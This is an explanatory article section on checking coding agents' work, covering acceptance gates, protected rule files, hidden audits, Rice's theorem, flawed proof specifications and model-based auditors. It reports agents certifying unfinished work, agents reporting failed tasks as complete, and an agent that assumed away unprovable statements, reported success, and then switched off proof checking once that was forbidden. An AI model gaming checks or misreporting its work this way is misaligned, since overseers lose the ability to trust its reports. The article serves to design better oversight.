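Agents without a clear acceptance criterion often approve their own unfinished work. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed tasks from one combination of model and harness, and described 35 reports in which the agent had certified its own work. No harness in the study gave the agent the acceptance criterion, so each agent had to invent one. In *ICAE-Bench*, ready-to-run examples improved results even on cases the agent hadn't seen, which suggests that agents given such checks don't always work only to pass them.

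Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates that return a reason with each rejection. Their agents handled airline bookings with tools that would carry out requests even if the airline's policy forbade them. Before each change to the database, the gates used fixed rules to compare the request with the booking records. With four gates, the success rate of GPT-4o mini, an old and inexpensive model, rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. Repeating the test with new random seeds gave almost the same improvement.

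The success rate improved most on the 26 tasks where a gate rejected something, rising from 13.8% to 33.1%. On one of these tasks, the agent kept triggering the same rejection and failed all five attempts. Reddy and colleagues didn't test rejections without reasons, so part of the benefit may come from the explanation rather than from blocking the action. The gates also judged single actions, not whether a whole task was finished.

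The gates varied widely in accuracy. The cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its rejections, but the baggage gate was right in only two of 42, so an agent that followed the baggage gate's feedback would usually have abandoned a correct action. Wrong feedback can do more harm inside the agent's loop than in a report to a person, because the agent may act on it immediately.

Feedback can also improve what an agent reports without improving its work. In *RUIBench* (2026), coding agents that controlled robots reported 87.5% of their failed tasks as complete. Telling them which actions had failed lowered this share to 81.2%. Automatic retries lowered it to 75.0%, but the agents did not complete more tasks.

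Repeated rejections may not be the agent's fault. In one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments, a coding agent failed every task after four attempts, while three others succeeded immediately. The harness had denied the failing agent permission to write files, and in a separate test that agent saved its work in a folder the gate didn't check. The gate correctly rejected an unchanged project each time, but no hint about the code would have helped.

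### Protecting the gate from the agent

The simplest precaution is to stop the agent from changing the rules. *dunnit* reports any change to dod.yaml as a failure, and Anthropic's guide shows how a hook can block an edit to a protected file and give the agent the reason. That example covers only the agent's editing tools. A shell command could still change the file, so checking the diff afterwards remains useful. The hook's settings need protection too. *dunnit* suggests storing them in the project's `.claude/settings.json`, which isn't on its default list of protected files. An organisation can instead put the hook in centrally managed settings, where, according to Anthropic's documentation, a project's settings can't disable it.

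Protected rules don't prevent the fake call to the selection service, because the agent that makes it obeys every rule, but a second audit withheld from the agent can. The agent might see the presence checks and reference counts while it works, and the developer could run ablation and further hidden tests afterwards. The second audit remains independent only while the agent doesn't receive its findings. If the developer sends each failure back for repair, the agent can gradually fit its work to the second audit as well, much as Bhardwaj and colleagues' repaired gates came to pass every test in the original set.

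Reporting one verdict at the end avoids this problem and the extra false accepts that retries cause. In the illustration, the number of incomplete deliveries that pass would stay at 60. However, a person would have to deal with all 180 rejections, including many that the agent could have fixed in a minute if it had been told that a file was missing.

For a library like the one in the Microsoft study, it seems sensible to use protected rules and repair hints inside the loop to catch simple omissions, then run a withheld audit with a single verdict before merging. None of these studies has compared this arrangement with its alternatives. Anyone who tries it should record how many attempts each delivery took, because a pass on the tenth attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

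## What fixed rules cannot decide

A gate can enforce only what its checks can decide. Fixed rules cannot decide whether work meets some requirements, either because doing so is mathematically impossible or because nobody has settled exactly what the requirements mean.

### Rice's theorem

A program's behaviour is what it does when it runs, regardless of how its source code is written. In modern terms, Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no program can decide correctly in every case which ones have it.

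Sorting correctly is a behaviour of this kind. Suppose someone had written a perfect checker, `sorts_correctly`, which reads the source of any program and always gives the right answer. The following function could then find out whether any program `a` ever finishes when it receives the input `i`:

```python
def finishes(a, i):
    def t(rows):
        a(i)
        return sorted(rows)
    return sorts_correctly(t)
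```

The inner program `t` runs `a` on `i`, ignores the result and then sorts its rows. It sorts them correctly if `a` finishes, but never returns anything if `a` runs forever. The checker's verdict on whether `t` sorts correctly therefore reveals whether `a` finishes.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine in every case whether a program finishes or runs forever. If `finishes` existed, someone could write a program that runs `finishes` on itself and then does the opposite, stopping if the result is "runs forever" and running forever if the result is "finishes". `finishes` would be wrong about that program, so it can't exist, and neither can the perfect checker. The proof barely depends on sorting, so it also works for other behaviours.

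A similar argument applies to whether a demo uses its library. If a demo calls the sort service only after running `a(i)`, a tool can determine whether the call ever happens only by determining whether `a(i)` finishes. Every call-graph tool must therefore give a wrong answer or no answer for some programs, although most of the errors that Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski found came from ordinary Python features.

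Rice's theorem concerns how programs behave, so it doesn't apply to questions about the text of a project. A program can always check whether `sort.ts` exists, whether it contains a class called `SortService` and whether a method's body is empty. These questions aren't about behaviour, because two programs can behave identically even if only one contains that class.

Checks of behaviour can still be useful even if they miss some faulty programs or reject some correct ones. A correct test can prove that a function is faulty but not that it is free of faults. Type checkers instead accept only programs whose types they can verify, so they reject some that would have run without a type error.

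Narrowing the question can also make it decidable. No program can decide for every function whether it sorts all lists correctly, but a test can always determine whether one function sorts 28 given lists correctly within a second each. Rice expected there to be "special methods for particular functions".

A language model is also a program, so by the theorem it can't decide correctness in every case either. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer a model to a fixed rule.

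### When the proof is right and the specification is wrong

A proof covers far more than a test suite. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the code should do, and a program called a prover tries to prove that the code meets it for every input the specification allows. This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the prover may fail to find a proof even when the code is correct. Even if it succeeds, the specification may not describe what the user wanted.

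Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, tested whether a language model could answer that question. For each of 12 small Python tasks, they prepared one sound package and one with a planted defect. Each package contained a program, a specification and a proof. All 24 passed the prover, including the defective ones.

| What was wrong | Found at first | Found after retries |
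|---|---:|---:|
| The specification required too little of the result | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| An added rule replaced part of the program's execution without justification | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The proof didn't match the source code | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The rules describing the programming language were wrong | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In one defective package, an added rule skipped the program's faulty code and supplied the required result. The prover accepted this because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the rules it receives.

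The auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, saw one package at a time, without its label, its twin or the author's account of the work. On the first attempt, it found 10 of the 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound packages. The audits of the other two defective packages ended in capacity errors at the model's provider and produced no report. Zhai and colleagues allowed one retry for each, and both retries found the defect.

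With only 12 defects, even a perfect result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 76%. The defects were artificial, and the one expert who confirmed them was an author of the study who knew which packages were supposed to be defective.

A similar defect had arisen naturally in their earlier work, in a function that had to split text at whitespace. The proof passed even though the specification recognised only four whitespace characters and the standard version of Python recognises 29. Zhai and colleagues corrected the list and compared it with Python's behaviour for all 1,114,112 possible Unicode characters, which settled the matter because the number of characters is finite.

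Fixed rules can catch some other gaps in a specification, once someone has decided what it must cover. In another experiment, agents wrote specifications for small programs, and some of them proved claims about a loop, but those claims excluded every positive input. The proofs were valid, but the acceptance program rejected the claims because it had a list of inputs that every claim had to include.

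Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes defects that survived proof in a collection of security software written mostly by coding agents. The code is in SPARK, a form of Ada designed for proof, and the prover established 49,280 statements about it. Even so, one agent swapped two of the inputs to each key when it wrote the code that derives encryption keys for SSH, a protocol for secure connections. In a test against OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the connection appeared to work until the first encrypted packet, which decrypted incorrectly.

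The agent's code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, always packed two bits into each number. This is correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones, and the official test values for those versions exposed the mistake.

For both components, the proofs established only that the code couldn't fail while running, for instance by reading outside an array. Nobody had stated the order of the SSH values as something to prove. These cases are therefore weaker evidence about specifications than the planted defects, whose specifications were supposed to describe the program's results. But they show that even a large number of proved statements reveals little about what was left out.

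SPARK has an instruction, `pragma Assume`, that makes the prover accept a statement without proof. The agent used it on statements it couldn't prove and then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent started excluding whole sections of code from the proof with the setting `SPARK_Mode => Off`. A text search can find every use of that setting, but some uses are legitimate, such as in code that handles network connections, so an audit should list each use for a person to review.

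### Requirements that need judgement

Some requests have more than one reasonable meaning. *Intent Formalization* (2026) uses the example of removing duplicates from a list of numbers. Given the list 1, 2, 2, 3, the user may want to keep one copy of each number (1, 2, 3) or remove every number that appears more than once (1, 3). A program can check for either result, but it can't determine which one the user meant.

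Anthropic suggests that two experts judging an evaluation task independently should reach the same verdict. A requirement that fails this standard isn't ready to become a rule. Many benchmark tasks probably fail it because of where they come from. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers wrote the original problem descriptions for one another and often settled the details in long discussions. The tests check the particular change that resulted.

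Appearance is also hard to check with fixed rules. Philipp's collection includes a messaging application, and no statement for the prover could express whether its interface looked acceptable. A port such as the Microsoft table is easier to check, because the original shows what the result should look like. A program can compare sizes and colours, or two screenshots pixel by pixel, but someone still has to choose how much difference to allow. The number of changed pixels is a poor guide, because moving the whole table by one pixel may change thousands of them without any user noticing, while a missing minus sign changes only a few and makes a value wrong.

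Maintainability, or how easily other developers can understand and change the code, is even harder to judge with fixed rules. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared the tests in SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of maintainers, the people who look after the software. METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 pull requests by AI models as they would in real life. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written the code.

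The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged months or years before, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests.

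The maintainers' reasons included poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to solve the reported problem. Better tests could catch many of the last two problems. Fixed rules could probably catch some of the quality problems too, since the maintainers had no access to the automated style checks their projects normally run.

The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after the first review. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. However, the maintainers were told to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient.

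Maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes that their own projects had once merged, so "good enough to merge" isn't a stable property that a rule could reproduce. METR suggests that some of the rejections reflect personal judgement about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to acceptable on average.

### Language models as auditors

FaithDetector used a language model to check agents' reports. Two other studies from 2026 used models to audit the delivered code itself.

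Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had Claude Code rebuild ten standard Linux tools from their manuals. One agent turned each manual into a checklist of features and a set of tests, and others designed and wrote the program. An agent with a fresh context then audited the program by reading the code, running it on inputs the agent chose, and comparing the program with the manual and the checklist.

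The auditor returned one of three verdicts: ACCEPT if it found nothing missing or wrong, KICK BACK to return its findings for repair, or ESCALATE to refer an ambiguity in the manual to a person. Escalating is a sensible way to handle requests like "remove duplicates", because the auditor doesn't have to guess.

The audits found many real defects but missed some large ones. In `less`, a program for reading text files, the code accepted and stored eleven options but never used them. Four audits missed this, as did a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, partly because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. The agents' version of `make`, which builds software from source code, passed all their tests and more than 20 audits while it could still build little more than a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they tried to build the Linux kernel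 and 17 other packages, and repairs took about another week.

Some findings were wrong. An auditor decided that `grep`, a text search tool, should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, although the manual says a negative limit means no limit. Another agent made the change, and the next audit reversed it.

Shafique and colleagues don't report what share of defects the audits caught, so their results can't be compared directly with the perfect score in the planted-defect study. The tasks were also very different, since the planted defects were in short functions, while the agents' versions of `less` and `make` contain about 19,600 and 14,400 lines of code.

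A simple rule might have found the eleven unused options. Each option's value must be stored in a variable, so a program could list those variables in seconds and flag any that the code never reads. The rule would not have revealed that `make` couldn't build real software. Finding that required running `make` on realistic work.

The second study, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, separates writing the requirements from judging the code. An agent first explores the project as it was before the change and writes a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. Each criterion *i* has a weight *wᵢ* from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). A second model then reads the task, the diff and the criteria, without seeing the weights or running any code. It sets *sᵢ* to 1 if the change meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't,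 and the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

score = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

A rubric costs about 25 cents to write, and each judgement costs about half a cent.

Gerek and colleagues compared the scores with test results for 7,291 changes from SWE-bench Verified. When one change passed its tests and another failed on the same task, the passing change received the higher rubric score about 83% of the time. But 17.9% of the failing changes scored at least as high as the average passing change, and 7.8% of the passing changes scored no higher than the average failing one.

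These figures measure agreement with the tests, which are sometimes wrong. One Django task was to stop a crash that occurs when a user enters an out-of-range year. The test passes only if the result is exactly "0-0-0", which is not specified in the request. All 15 AI systems failed it, although nine of their solutions handled the crash reasonably and met every criterion in the rubric. In another Django task, grading with the rubric revealed that a solution that had passed the tests removed a behaviour the project needed.

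The judge also made mistakes that a fixed rule would not. Four solutions to a third Django task made the same change to one setting and nothing else, yet three scored 0.76 and the other 0.24. In Astropy, a library for astronomers, one solution scored 0.943 even though a syntax error stopped Python from loading the code. A parser would have caught that error.

When the judge assessed the same changes five times with the same rubric, 4.8% of its verdicts on individual criteria varied. Writing a new rubric had a larger effect, shifting a change's score by an average of 0.11. Gerek and colleagues tested only Python projects, with one model writing the rubrics and one judging. They haven't established how often the criteria are unfair or incomplete, and the projects' own solutions, which are known to work, scored only 0.814 on average.

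Irrelevant features of the work can also sway a model. Gerek and colleagues cite research in which judges favoured longer answers, changed their choice between two solutions when the order was reversed, or changed a correct verdict after a rewrite that didn't change the code's behaviour. A persuasive completion report could presumably do the same, which is a good reason to keep it from the auditor, as Zhai and colleagues did with the authors' accounts.

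A fixed rule has none of these problems, but it can find only what someone thought to encode. The two approaches work best in sequence. When a model finds a real gap, such as an option that does nothing, a developer can write a test or rule that checks every later delivery for it, without relying on the model to notice it again.

### Which method for which requirement

Model-based audits need occasional comparison with human verdicts to make sure they are accurate, and human review is slow and expensive. It therefore makes sense to use rules and tests wherever they can settle a requirement, and to save models and people for the rest. For the table library, the work could be divided like this:

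| Requirement | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A named item exists | Rules | The selection cell declares the five properties in the task file |
| The project builds | Rules | The build command succeeds in a clean container |
| The code is more than a stub | Rules for obvious stubs, a model for code that only looks complete | The method for the sort direction always returns "ascending" |
| The demo uses the library | Rules, then tests with the library code disabled | The demo calls the selection service, and selection fails without it |
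| A stated behaviour works | Tests | Two clicks on a heading put the rows in descending order |
| The code follows the project's style | Rules | A style checker reports no errors |
| The checks cover the whole request | A model to look for gaps, a person to approve the list | No test covers the arrow keys |
| The library looks like the original | Tests for sizes and colours, a person for the overall impression | The selected row has the right background colour |
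| Other developers can maintain the code | A model to point out problems, a person to decide | The demo contains a second copy of the sorting code |
| An ambiguous request has the intended meaning | A person | "Production-grade" may or may not include a packaging manifest |
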